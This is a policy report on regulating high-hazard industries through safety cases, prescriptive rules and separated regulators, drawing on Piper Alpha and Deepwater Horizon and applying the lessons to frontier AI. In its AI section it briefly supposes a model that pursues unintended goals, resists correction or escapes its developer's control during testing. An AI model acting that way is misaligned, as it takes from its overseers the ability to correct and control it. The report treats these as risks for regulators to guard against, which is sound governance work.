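# Safety cases and the separation of regulators from promoters in regulating advanced AI

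## Three ways of regulating dangerous industries

Serious accidents are rare in high-hazard industries such as offshore oil drilling, nuclear power, aviation and chemical manufacturing, but a single one can kill many people or pollute a coastline for years. Governments regulate these industries more closely than ordinary businesses, and over several decades they have come to rely on three arrangements. They can require an operator to argue in writing that its plant is safe before it starts work, set detailed technical standards, and separate the agency that enforces safety from the one that promotes the industry. People who want to regulate the companies building the most capable AI models have recently become interested in all three, but they disagree about which would work for AI.

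High-hazard industries are hard to regulate because their disasters are too rare for regulators to learn by trial and error. A road-safety agency can change a rule and count the crashes a year later, but the count of disasters on a drilling rig is nearly always zero, whatever the rule. *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a 2018 National Academies report to the US pipeline regulator, points out that a long quiet spell can persuade a regulator that its rules work when they do not, and that one catastrophe can discredit sound rules. Big accidents are also hard to foresee. Small faults occur all the time in any complicated plant, and safety devices or alert staff catch them, until two or more coincide in a way that no one expected. The sociologist Charles Perrow, on whose work the report draws, called such accidents "normal accidents".

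### The three arrangements

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. The standard definition, which the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) takes from a British military standard, adds that the case must be "compelling, comprehensible and valid". Any company can write one for its own use, but in a safety case regime, a hazardous activity cannot legally start or continue until a regulator has accepted the operator's case. Britain built such a regime for offshore oil after the Piper Alpha platform fire of 1988. The current rules, the UK Government's *Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, place the burden on the duty holder, the company legally responsible for controlling the hazard. The operator of a production platform must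 normally submit its case at least six months before operations begin. The case must show that the company has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, assessed how likely and how bad each would be, and taken suitable measures against them. The usual standard for "safe enough" is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which requires the company to keep reducing risk until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth.

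A prescriptive standard specifies the equipment, test or procedure that a company must use. Many such standards govern well control, which covers the equipment, tests and procedures that keep oil and gas from escaping a well under pressure. The most important equipment is the blowout preventer (BOP), a stack of heavy valves that can clamp around the drill pipe or, with its blind shear rams, cut through the pipe and seal the hole. The US rule on testing it leaves little to judgement. *What are the BOP system testing requirements?*, in the government's online text of federal regulations (eCFR), requires a crew to begin a new pressure test before midnight on the fourteenth day after the last one, or the thirtieth day for the blind shear rams. The crew first tests at low pressure, between 250 and 350 pounds per square inch. If the initial pressure exceeds 500, they must bleed it back to zero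 and begin again. They then test at high pressure, and the equipment must generally hold each pressure for five minutes, with a chart or digital recorder running. An operator can ask permission to test every 21 days instead, but only with a monitoring plan that includes continuous sensor readings and quarterly reports.

Separation concerns who regulates an industry, whatever the rules are. A promoter is a public body meant to expand an industry or raise revenue from it, for instance by selling drilling leases. A body that must both promote an industry and regulate its safety has a dual mandate, as the US Atomic Energy Commission did until Congress broke it up in the 1970s. An official at such a body who delays a project on safety grounds also misses a production target, and a chief responsible for both jobs settles the conflict, often out of public view. Separation gives the two jobs to bodies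 with different heads, budgets and legal duties. In British waters, an oil company submits its plan for developing a field to the Oil and Gas Authority, and its safety case to the Health and Safety Executive acting jointly with a government minister, so even this split is not quite complete.

### Capture, and why the choices are independent

A dual mandate is set by statute, unlike regulatory capture, in which a regulator's conduct comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture can occur without bribery because regulators get most of their information from the companies, recruit from them, and hear from them every week, while the public tends to take notice only after a disaster. An agency whose sole duty is safety can also be captured, so separating regulation from promotion removes one source of pressure but leaves others.

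In August 2026, the US Interior Department proposed updates to its rule on exploratory drilling in the Arctic, promising to "unleash American Energy Dominance while maintaining strong safety and environmental oversight" (Oil & Gas Online, *Department Of The Interior Proposes Targeted Updates To Arctic Exploratory Drilling Rule*). The same department must therefore decide how much of either aim to give up when energy production and oversight conflict, though this is not evidence that the proposed rule is unsafe.

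A country can adopt any one of the three arrangements without the others. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010, the Interior Department set up a separate bureau for offshore safety, but it kept its extensive prescriptive rules and did not introduce a general safety case regime. In July 2026 it finished merging that bureau with the one that handles leasing. *Interior seals offshore energy agency merger* (Stevenson, 2026) reported objections from Democrats and environmentalists that this undid key reforms, and *Dems request probe of offshore agency reorganization* (Northey and Stevenson, 2026) reported lawmakers' fears of weaker oversight. A month after the merger, the fourteen-day pressure test was still in force. Conversely, a ministry that depends on oil royalties could run a safety case regime, since companies could submit the same written argument to any regulator, though the ministry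 might not reject a bad one.

### Means and ends, micro and macro

Regulators and companies usually classify safety rules as "prescriptive" or "performance-based". The National Academies' committee found that people use both labels inconsistently. Its chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* proposes classifying rules by two questions instead.

A regulation can require a means, such as installing a particular type of valve, or an end, such as being able to evacuate a building within a set time. It can also target a single contributor to a problem (micro) or the problem as a whole (macro). American car regulation has both micro and macro rules. Separate safety standards cover lights, brakes and stability, each of which is one factor in crashes. For fuel economy, regulators set an average that a carmaker's whole fleet must reach, and leave weight, engines and aerodynamics to the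 company.

The National Academies' *Incentives of the Offshore Oil and Gas Industry Regulatory Structure* (2023) applied the scheme to offshore drilling, with roughly this result:

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
| **Micro** | Pressure-test the blowout preventer on a fixed schedule | Have a blowout preventer that can seal the well |
| **Macro** | Run a safety management system; write a safety case | Keep risk as low as reasonably practicable; pay for the damage from a spill |

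The blowout preventer appears twice because US law prescribes both actions and a result for it. Besides the testing schedule, a more general rule, *What are the general requirements for BOP systems and system components?* in the eCFR, requires the preventer to be capable of closing and sealing the well against the highest pressure the operator expects at the surface. That is a result, and a micro one, since it concerns a single barrier. The same rule also lists the industry standards that the equipment has to meet.

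The management-system rule is the main American example of macro-means. It requires each offshore operator to identify and assess the risks of its operations, write a plan for managing them, and revise the plan as conditions change. It does not set a numerical safety target.

The safety case goes in the same cell, although its defenders often present it as the opposite of prescription. NOPSEMA's *The safety case in context* (2020), guidance from Australia's offshore safety regulator, describes the Australian regime as goal-setting, meaning that the law states the result and the operator decides how to achieve it. The committee would answer that the rule still prescribes a way of managing, because a company must do the analysis and write it up. Both descriptions are fair, because a safety case regime combines a compulsory method with an open-ended goal, ALARP, which belongs in the macro-ends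 cell.

A safety case regime differs from a management-system rule in that operators need permission before they start work, a difference the table does not show. North Sea regulators review an operator's documents beforehand. American regulators generally do not, and the 2023 study noted that a deficient management system may therefore be discovered only in an audit held every three years, or after a major failure. Deepwater production is a partial exception, since operators must submit a plan that the study likened to a safety case. The 2018 committee treated prior approval as a way of enforcing rules, separate from their design. A proposal for "safety cases" in a new industry therefore leaves much open unless it specifies who must accept them and which activities require that acceptance.

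Flexible rules also shift work onto whoever checks compliance. An inspector can read a pressure chart in minutes, but judging the quality of a company's risk analysis takes trained auditors and a lot of time. Canada's federal pipeline regulator said that auditing one company's management programs took nearly a year, according to the case studies in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*. In the United States, federal staff used a 132-page manual to review the largest pipeline systems. State inspectors, many of whom lacked auditing skills, used an 11-page form for local gas networks, mostly to check whether the paperwork existed. Both countries ended up mixing detailed standards with management-system rules. The study concludes that claims that one type of rule is superior to another are too often anecdotal.

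### What changes with AI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws usually define it by the computing power used to train it, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models. Three kinds of catastrophe are at issue. A model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, it could carry out or assist a crippling cyberattack, or its developers could lose control of it, so that it pursues goals nobody intended and resists correction. Some people dispute this starting point. Before the first international AI safety summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) recorded complaints from industry, academia and civil society that a focus on extreme risks neglected harms people were already suffering.

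A frontier model differs from a rig or a reactor in several ways that matter for regulation. One model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry, and other companies build products on top of it, so many of the risks depend on how it is used as well as on the model itself. Developers often release new versions and connect old ones to new tools, whereas a platform can stay in the same place for decades. Anyone with a trained model's file can copy it at almost no cost, and no one can recall the copies. Engineers can calculate the pressure at which a steel valve will fail, but a model learns its behaviour from vast amounts of data, and its developers often cannot explain why it gave a particular answer. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and noted further objections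 to the comparison: AI is harder to detect than nuclear technology, it develops faster and less predictably, and people disagree about the risks themselves. Hatz still defends the comparison, partly because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would fail for AI.

Özcan found in *Establishing AI risk thresholds* that in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, government agencies commonly decide how much risk is acceptable and companies must then show that their products are safe enough. Some people want the same for frontier AI developers, who would need a regulator to accept a safety case before they trained or released a dangerous model. Others would start with specific technical requirements, because they think inspectors can check these and companies cannot argue their way out of them. Advocates of separating regulators from promoters care most that the body judging the models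 has no stake in the AI industry's growth. Their opponents expect a stand-alone safety agency to lack knowledge and block too much, and would leave the work to existing bodies. Some people would give much of the checking to private assessors licensed by the government, or to overseers paid by the industry. Sceptics doubt that anyone can yet write a convincing safety case for a frontier model, or that a regulator could learn enough about one to act in time.

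## The case for making developers prove safety first

People who want frontier developers to satisfy a regulator before releasing a dangerous model often point to the North Sea, where Britain has run a safety case regime for more than thirty years. Britain introduced the regime after an accident on a platform that government inspectors had visited regularly.

### Piper Alpha and the Cullen inquiry

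On 6 July 1988, the crew of Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform operated by Occidental Petroleum, had taken one of two pumps out of service for maintenance. The pumps handled condensate, a light liquid consisting mainly of propane. Workers had also removed the idle pump's pressure relief valve and covered the opening with a metal plate, which they had not secured. Platforms use a permit-to-work system, in which written permits record what is out of use and who has cleared it to run again, but Piper Alpha's system failed at the change of shift. The incoming crew did not know that the valve was missing, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Pressing Campaign to Improve Offshore Safety*, and when the other pump stopped that evening, they started the one without a valve. The inquiry thought the most likely cause of the first explosion was a leak of as little as 30 kilograms of condensate over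 thirty seconds, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

Oil & Gas Journal (1990) reported that the explosion knocked out the main power supply and the control room. The fire pumps, which should have started automatically, were on manual control. Life rafts failed to inflate, and pipelines kept feeding gas to the fire. The disaster killed 167 men. Many were in the accommodation block, and more of them might have lived if someone had told them to get out by any means they could.

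Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry, and the government published his report in November 1990. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, summarised it for Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control, and found that Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained.

Piper Alpha had broken safety rules before the fire. Inspectors had found deficiencies on the platform, and its permit-to-work system had already broken down in a fatal accident in 1987, for which a court fined Occidental. Enforcing the rules had therefore exposed the weakness that destroyed the platform a year later, but the prosecution had not fixed it. Cullen attributed this to the government putting too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed safety. An inspector could record a faulty item or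 punish a particular breach without learning whether managers were making the permit system work every day.

A simpler explanation is that Britain had too few inspectors. Frank Dobson, speaking for the opposition, said the energy department had employed eight full-time field inspectors for 217 installations, and quoted Cullen's description of inspectors as "inadequately trained, guided and led". Wakeham replied that the number of inspectors had doubled to 60 since 1980. Cullen asked for both different rules and a better inspectorate, and Piper Alpha alone cannot show which would have done more good.

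Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that operators should formally assess their installations and submit the result to the regulator as a safety case, and that no new installation should start up until the regulator had accepted it. Operators would also have to audit their own safety management, and the regulator would check the audits. New regulations should mostly set goals, although Cullen expected some detailed rules would still be necessary. He also recommended moving responsibility for offshore safety from the energy department to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's general workplace safety regulator.

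Cullen's recommendations on pipeline valves show what goal-setting meant in practice. A subsea isolation valve can shut off a pipeline before it reaches the platform, and gas from pipelines had fed the fire on Piper Alpha. Cullen nevertheless recommended against requiring such valves immediately. Each operator was to demonstrate in its safety case that it had adequate protection against pipeline hazards, according to a ministerial answer in Hansard's *Offshore installations*. Cullen also thought a single permit-to-work system for the whole industry was neither necessary nor practicable. The government still set some rules directly, however, and had issued regulations on emergency shutdown valves before the inquiry reported.

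### How the offshore regime works

The idea had precedents in the nuclear and chemical industries. After a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, Parliament introduced licensing for nuclear sites, and British nuclear operators have long had to justify the safety of their plants to specialist inspectors. Regulations of 1984 also required large chemical plants to submit safety reports. These rules followed a 1974 explosion at Flixborough, which killed 28 workers, and several accidents elsewhere in Europe.

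Cullen went further than the rules for chemical plants. *Control of Major Hazards Offshore* (Barrell, 1992) explained that a chemical company had only to provide information, while an offshore operator had to demonstrate that its arrangements were adequate. Barrell, who headed HSE's offshore division, thought it would be inconsistent to demand a demonstration and then not rule on it. Some in the industry objected that formal acceptance went beyond what was required of chemical plants. Barrell saw the safety case as mainly a tool for managers rather than the regulator. Managers would come to understand the risks of their own installation by analysing them, and only they could run it safely.

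The first offshore safety case regulations came into force in May 1993. The 2005 regulations replaced them in April 2006 and still cover estuaries and other internal waters. The 2015 regulations, which implemented a European directive, now apply in the open sea. HSE and the government's offshore environmental regulator judge the cases together as the Offshore Major Accident Regulator.

Under the UK Government's 2015 regulations, the operator of a planned production platform must send the regulator a design notification early enough to act on the regulator's comments, which can take up to three months to arrive. The operator also lists the platform's "safety and environmental-critical elements". These are the parts, including computer programs, whose failure could cause or substantially contribute to a major accident, or whose purpose is to prevent or limit one. A blowout preventer, a gas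 detector and the software that shuts down a compressor would all normally qualify.

An independent verifier then examines those parts and the documents behind them, and continues to do so for as long as the installation exists. Verifiers cannot check anything they have been responsible for, and must be sufficiently independent of the managers who were responsible for it. The operator appoints the verifier, which is an obvious weakness. But the operator must record any reservations the verifier expresses about the list or the inspection scheme, and consider them before assuring the regulator that the list and the maintenance are suitable.

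Besides the hazards and precautions described earlier, the safety case must show that the operator's management system is adequate to keep it within the law, that the operator manages its contractors satisfactorily, and that sufficiently independent auditors check the system. These requirements respond to the failures on Piper Alpha. The regulator can ask for more information or changes before it decides. Owners of mobile drilling rigs go through a similar process, but submit their cases three months before moving the rig into position instead of six months before production.

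Once the regulator accepts a safety case, the operator commits an offence if it departs from the procedures in it, unless, for example, following them would have endangered people and there was no time to revise the case. To make a material change, the operator must normally submit the revision three months ahead and wait for acceptance. It must review the whole case at least every five years, and whenever the regulator tells it to. Drilling a well requires a separate notice, usually 21 days beforehand, and cannot begin if the regulator objects.

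The regulator can also stop work that it has already allowed. It can order an operator to revise its safety case and, if the revision is unsatisfactory, suspend the case, which means the installation must shut down. It can also prohibit operation if it believes the measures against a major accident are insufficient. If an activity significantly raises the risk of a major accident, operators themselves must reduce the risk, suspending the activity if necessary, and notify the regulator within 24 hours.

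HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) examined how the first version of the regulations was working. Operators submitted all 216 cases for existing installations on time, and could keep working until November 1995 while HSE assessed them. By the end of March 1995, HSE had accepted 89 cases. It had planned to finish assessing 118 by then. It raised its concerns in formal "issue notes", and had sent 588 at the two most serious levels. In a sample of cases, about 10% of the notes led to tangible improvements, defined as engineering changes or significant management changes. The rest produced clarifications or additional information. Individual changes cost between about £10,000 and £8 million.

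HSE argued that the indirect effect could be at least as large as this ten per cent, because companies that expected a thorough assessment had an incentive to fix problems before they submitted anything. That is plausible but, as HSE acknowledged, hard to measure. Compliance cost the industry between £1.2 billion and £1.4 billion to the end of 1995, or roughly £6 million per installation.

The same evaluation gives some support to Barrell's view that operators learn by writing the case. Researchers from Aberdeen University interviewed managers at 21 companies, who generally said the rules had focused attention on the most important risks. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems, while most of the others gave more credit to the Cullen report. However, companies often hired contractors to do the numerical risk assessment, so the people running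 a platform did not always do the analysis that was meant to teach them about it. Whether the regulations reduced accidents is a separate question, and any answer must account for failures such as the faulty safety case for the Royal Air Force's Nimrod aircraft.

### How safe is safe enough?

A regulator that accepts or rejects safety cases needs a standard to judge them by. Britain's standard, ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), comes from a 1949 case, *Edwards v. The National Coal Board*, about whether a mine owner should have secured the roof and sides of an underground road. The Court of Appeal held that an owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and can refuse a precaution only if these are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The Health and Safety Executive's guidance to its inspectors adds that a company's ability to pay is irrelevant.

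ALARP applies within limits that HSE developed for nuclear power after the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended in 1986 that it publish guidelines on tolerable risk. HSE later extended the limits to other industries. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, an activity is normally unacceptable if it exposes a worker to more than a 1-in-1,000 chance of death each year, or a member of the public to more than 1 in 10,000. Below one in a million, HSE regards the risk as broadly acceptable and usually asks for nothing more, although the duty to take reasonable precautions remains. Between these limits, the risk is tolerable only if the company has reduced it as far as reasonably practicable. For major industrial sites, HSE also regards an accident that would kill 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year.

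Suppose that a chemical plant has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of an explosion that would kill 50 people living nearby. This is within the limit of 1 in 5,000, so the plant may operate, but the company must consider further precautions. One of them would halve the risk, and the plant will run for another 20 years. The expected number of lives saved is:

50 × (1/10,000 − 1/20,000) × 20 = 0.05

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, this benefit is worth £100,000. The company can refuse the precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to that benefit, not just higher. Regulators express this with a disproportion factor. With a factor of 10, the company would have to spend up to £1 million. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'* currently puts the official value slightly higher, at £2,264,000 per workplace death in 2025 prices, which raises the benefit to about £113,000 and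 the ceiling to £1.13 million.

The result depends heavily on the factor, which is a matter of judgement. HSE's rules of thumb allow a factor of up to 3 for risks to workers and 2 to 10 for risks to the public, depending on how high the risk is. If the 50 people were a platform's crew, a factor of 3 would reduce the ceiling to about £340,000. No court has set these numbers, and HSE has no formula for them. A full calculation would also count injuries and, where relevant, environmental damage.

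HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says that a company cannot use a cost-benefit analysis to justify an intolerable risk, or to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is clearly at least as effective. It also warns that some inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more. If such an error meant that the true chance of an explosion in the example was 3 in 10,000, the plant would be over the limit for a disaster of this size, and the company would have to reduce the risk almost regardless of cost.

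### From oil platforms to AI models

Engineers were already writing safety cases for some uses of machine learning, such as driverless vehicles, when researchers proposed them for frontier models in 2024. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) asked how a developer could justify the claim that its AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue, for example, that a model is not capable enough to cause one, or that the company's controls would prevent it. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) focused on governance. They thought companies could use safety cases for their own decisions and governments could use them in regulation, but that more work was needed before either could rely heavily on them.

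The UK's AI Security Institute, a government research body then called the AI Safety Institute, took up the idea the same year. Geoffrey Irving announced in *Safety Cases at AISI* (2024) that its researchers would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed, with a focus on loss of control. A sketch sets out the argument a developer would need to make and identifies the missing evidence. In *Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety* (2025), Hilton, Buhl and colleagues at the institute argued that writing and reviewing such cases would help companies keep many of the safety commitments they made at the 2024 Seoul summit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), by researchers at a British doctoral centre for safe AI, reports that the idea had by then entered developers' safety policies and international research agendas. The researchers support safety cases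 but want to use methods from established safety engineering to rethink how AI researchers have approached them.

One reason to make AI developers prove safety first is that they know more about their models than outsiders do. They have the training records, the internal test results, the unreleased versions and the people who built the model, while an outside tester may see a nearly finished model for a few weeks. Barrell's argument about oil companies is arguably stronger for AI, because developers often cannot explain why their models behave as they do. A company that had to write down why its model was safe would have to identify the facts it was relying on, and might find that it had no evidence for some of them.

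But the company that knows the most is also best placed to leave out evidence that would damage its case. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators should also review a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous, so that they do not hear only from the developer. British offshore law has no exact equivalent, although the independent verifier partly serves this purpose. For AI, a risk case would be useful only if its writers had enough access to the model to find what the developer had missed or omitted.

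Advocates also argue that detailed rules for AI would go out of date. A list of tests written for chatbots in 2023 would have missed many of the hazards of later systems that work for hours on a company's computers with little supervision. A developer that must identify every route to a catastrophe has to consider new ones as they appear, without waiting for lawmakers. Cullen reasoned similarly about subsea valves, since platforms differed and the operator could work out which protection suited its own. A safety case regime for AI would still need some fixed rules, because the law would have to specify which developers must submit a case. The usual criterion is the amount of computing power used in training, which is itself a detailed technical rule that could go out of date.

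Advocates also want the burden of proof to fall on whoever creates the risk. A regulator that can act only after showing that a product is dangerous must allow it when nobody knows whether it is. Under a safety case regime, that product would stay off the market until the company had better evidence. *Affirmative Safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposed that developers of high-risk AI should have to present evidence that their activities keep risks below acceptable thresholds. The company that expects to profit from a model would then pay to investigate it. But a harmless and useful model could be delayed for months because nobody had found a good way to test it, so the merits of the approach depend heavily on how strict a standard regulators set and which models they apply it to.

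### What a legal duty would add

By December 2025, twelve companies had published a frontier AI framework, which describes how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), and these frameworks informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York. Some companies go further. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework provided for a safety case before the general release of a model that reached certain dangerous capabilities, but a governance body inside the company would decide whether the case was good enough.

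A company will find it hard to make that decision impartially. If it rejects its own safety case, it may lose months of revenue and fall behind its competitors. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* cites a warning by the governance researcher Jonas Schuett that the high cost of pausing development gives companies strong incentives to comply superficially. Under a legal duty modelled on the offshore regime, a developer could not proceed until someone who does not bear that cost had accepted its safety case.

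Existing AI laws stop short of making developers prove safety first. California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, follow it, and report on new models when they release them, but they don't need permission to release them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act, comes closer. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's risks acceptable, but they don't have to wait for the office to agree before releasing the model.

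A duty to submit a safety case would also make it harder for a company to change its commitments quietly. A developer can rewrite a voluntary framework to remove an inconvenient commitment, whereas an offshore operator needs the regulator's acceptance for any material change and commits an offence if it ignores the procedures in its case. The law would specify what every case must cover, so a company could not leave out the hazards it was least able to address. It would also apply to developers that publish no framework.

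Lawmakers could not copy the offshore rules unchanged. They would have to choose whether a developer needs its safety case accepted before training a model, before using it internally or only before release. A rule that applied only at release would do nothing about a model that escaped its developer's control during testing. Lawmakers would also have to define a material change. If every new version of a model counted, three months' notice could exceed the time between versions. If few versions counted, the accepted case might soon describe a model that the company no longer offered.

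The regulator would also need enough staff to read the safety cases. Barrell reported that HSE's offshore division grew from about 100 people in April 1991 to 226 a year later, and planned to reach about 400 by 1994. Its annual budget was to rise from £13 million to £35 million over four years. There are far fewer frontier developers than there were North Sea installations, but the regulator would have to compete with those developers for people who understand the models.

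## The case for detailed technical standards

A safety case regime needs a regulator who can judge a long argument about unfamiliar technology. Supporters of detailed technical standards would rather have the law specify equipment, tests and deadlines, so that an inspector only has to check whether the company complied. The United States has long regulated offshore drilling mainly this way, and added many more requirements after its largest offshore oil spill.

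### The Deepwater Horizon blowout

Deepwater Horizon was a floating rig that BP had hired from Transocean to drill the Macondo well, in about 5,000 feet of water off Louisiana. By 20 April 2010, the crew had finished drilling and were sealing the well so that another rig could produce the oil later. Several barriers should have kept the oil and gas underground, but they failed one after another.

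BP's contractor Halliburton had pumped cement to the bottom of the well to keep oil and gas from coming up. Some of Halliburton's laboratory tests had suggested that the mixture was unstable, according to the national commission that investigated the disaster. BP had specialists on board who could have examined the finished cement with instruments, but it sent them home without having them do so.

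The crew then carried out a negative pressure test, which should have revealed the leak. They lowered the pressure inside the well below that of the surrounding rock and checked whether it stayed low. Pressure in the drill pipe kept rising, eventually to 1,400 pounds per square inch, a sign that oil or gas was getting past the cement. But a second pipe into the well showed no flow. The crew and BP's supervisors trusted the second pipe, explained away the pressure in the first, and declared the test a success.

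Next, the crew began replacing heavy drilling mud with seawater, which removed the weight holding back the oil and gas. The rig's instruments showed abnormal pressures for at least half an hour, but the crew were busy with other tasks and did not recognise the danger until mud spilled onto the rig floor. By the time they tried to close the blowout preventer, gas had already risen past it into the pipe leading up to the rig. The gas exploded at 9:49 p.m.

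That left the blind shear ram, which should have cut the drill pipe and sealed the well. Investigators found that the pipe had buckled and lay off-centre, so the blades could not cut it cleanly. Eleven workers died, and oil and gas flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days (*Deepwater Horizon Ten Years Later*, a 2020 review by Harvard's environmental and energy law programme).

Supporters of detailed standards can point to gaps in the rules at two of these barriers. Federal rules did not require a negative pressure test or explain how to interpret one, and they required only one blind shear ram. The rules did require operators to show that the ram could cut the pipe they were using, but the official who approved BP's drilling permit testified that he had never asked for that proof. The commission concluded that the United States should add something like the North Sea's safety cases, but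 the Interior Department mostly wrote more rules.

### The rules that followed

Interior halted deepwater drilling in May 2010 and lifted the ban in October, but only for operators that could show they met its new requirements. It also issued a Drilling Safety Rule in October under an emergency procedure, and a final version in August 2012. According to Harvard EELP, the final rule required new tests of the cement and of the casing, the steel pipe that lines a well. A professional engineer had to certify both, and an independent third party had to verify that the blind shear ram would work. The rule also made the negative pressure test compulsory for wells with a blowout preventer on the seabed, as at Macondo, and for one other type of well.

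Interior also created the management-system rule described earlier, SEMS (Safety and Environmental Management System), in 2010. The rule made compulsory a voluntary programme published by the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's main trade association. In 2013, the new Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) gave workers a larger role in these systems and required operators to hire accredited outside auditors.

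The most detailed requirements came in the Well Control Rule of April 2016. Before issuing it, BSEE considered nearly 370 recommendations from the investigations and held more than 50 meetings with companies, regulators, environmental groups and others, according to the Interior Department (2016). The rule required two shear rams on a seabed blowout preventer, so that if one failed or met a thick joint, the other might still cut the pipe. It also required staff onshore to monitor data from the well and the blowout preventer in real time. BP had already been sending data ashore from Macondo, but nobody onshore had the job of watching it for signs of a blowout.

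Operators could not replace all this equipment at once, so BSEE set deadlines in stages, counted from the rule's publication:

| Deadline | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 2 years | Blowout preventers that can also cut the cables and wires that crews lower into a well |
| 3 years | Real-time monitoring; remotely controlled locks on the sealing rams of surface blowout preventers |
| 5 years | Two shear rams on seabed blowout preventers |
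| 7 years | Shear rams that centre the pipe while cutting it |

The requirement that most directly addressed the failure at Macondo therefore had the longest deadline, thirteen years after the accident.

The rule also gave third parties a larger role. Operators would have to use organisations approved by BSEE to verify critical equipment, and BSEE planned to publish a list of them. The rule made ten newer industry standards binding. The most important was API Standard 53, on installing and testing blowout preventers. Others covered the design of valves and wellheads, and quality management at the factories that make the equipment.

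### Ten years of revisions

The Trump administration ordered a review of the rule in 2017 and relaxed it in May 2019. Harvard EELP's *BSEE Blowout Preventer and Well Control Rule* cites press reports that BSEE had granted 1,700 waivers by then. Some of these may have approved equally safe alternatives, but such a large number still weakens the claim that fixed rules leave little to the regulator's judgement. Waivers also attract less attention than changes to the rule. BSEE's proposed revisions drew more than 118,000 comments, according to the Interior Department's *BSEE Finalizes Improved Blowout Preventer and Well Control Regulations* (2019). Environmental groups sued a month after the final version appeared, arguing that BSEE had disregarded the evidence behind the original rule.

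The Biden administration tightened the rule in August 2023. The Interior Department said in its announcement that the 2019 version had "weakened certain safety provisions". Offshore's *New Final Well Control Rule takes effect in October* lists the main changes. For example, remotely operated vehicles had to be able to open and close each shear ram, and operators had to send BSEE their test results within 72 hours if its inspectors could not attend the testing.

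In February 2026, BSEE proposed relaxing the rule again, but only slightly. Operators would have 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer. They would no longer have to send failure reports to BSEE if BSEE had appointed a third party to collect them, and they would keep their verifiers' qualifications on file instead of submitting them. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) estimated that these changes would save the industry $434,412 over ten years. Comments closed on 25 March, but BSEE had apparently not issued a final rule by early December 2026, so the 2023 version remains in force.

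A regulator can weaken a requirement without removing it, as BSEE's rules on third-party verifiers show. In 2016, BSEE planned to approve the verifiers itself. In 2019, it dropped the approved list and let operators choose any independent verifier that met certain criteria. In 2023, it required operators to submit the verifier's qualifications with their permit applications. Under the 2026 proposal, operators would submit them only if BSEE asked. Most of the 2016 rule has been more durable. BSEE says the 2019 revision left most of it unchanged, and seabed blowout preventers must still have two shear rams.

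### When fixed requirements make a well less safe

The industry's main objection is that a requirement suited to most wells can be dangerous in others. The American Petroleum Institute's *Blowout Preventer Systems and Well Control Revisions* (2018), a letter that six other trade associations also signed, claimed that some provisions of the 2016 rule had made drilling "less safe". Its main example was the drilling margin.

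Drilling mud has to be heavy enough to keep oil and gas out of the well, but not so heavy that it cracks the rock and drains away. The 2016 rule required the mud to be at least half a pound per gallon lighter than the weight expected to crack the rock. Suppose it takes mud of 14.0 pounds per gallon to hold back the oil and gas at a certain depth, and the rock cracks at 14.4. A crew could in principle drill with mud of 14.2, but the rule would limit them to 13.9, which would let the oil and gas in. The crew would have to stop drilling or get an exception.

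The associations called the half-pound margin "arbitrary", and BSEE had approved smaller margins for some wells. In 2018 BSEE proposed keeping the number but letting operators use a smaller margin if they could justify it with data. The associations wanted to remove the number and have BSEE approve a margin for each well. That might well be better engineering, but an official would then have to judge the company's analysis, which fixed rules are meant to avoid. There was also reason for caution, as BP had stopped drilling Macondo short of its planned depth because the margin had become too small.

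In their letter, the associations also objected to pressure-testing blowout preventers every 14 days, because each test wears out the rubber seals. API Standard 53 allowed 21 days between tests. The shorter interval means about 26 tests a year instead of 17, which appears to be the source of the associations' figure of 53% more testing. An industry critic of a later version of the rule told Hart Energy that raising blowout preventers to the surface more often means more people do dangerous work.

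These are reasonable arguments, but neither side had good data on the testing interval. The associations said that experience had proved 21 days safe, yet they also suggested a pilot programme to compare the two intervals if BSEE would not accept the longer one. A fixed number may just be the one regulators had when they wrote the rule, and they need a way to check whether it is right.

World Oil's *BSEE's well control rule is wrong approach toward the right goals* reported an industry safety body's fear that real-time monitoring would lead people onshore to overrule the crew, who understand the situation best. According to Offshore Engineer's *BSEE's well control rule under fire*, BSEE's director, Brian Salerno, replied that monitoring would provide "a second set of eyes" and would not shift authority.

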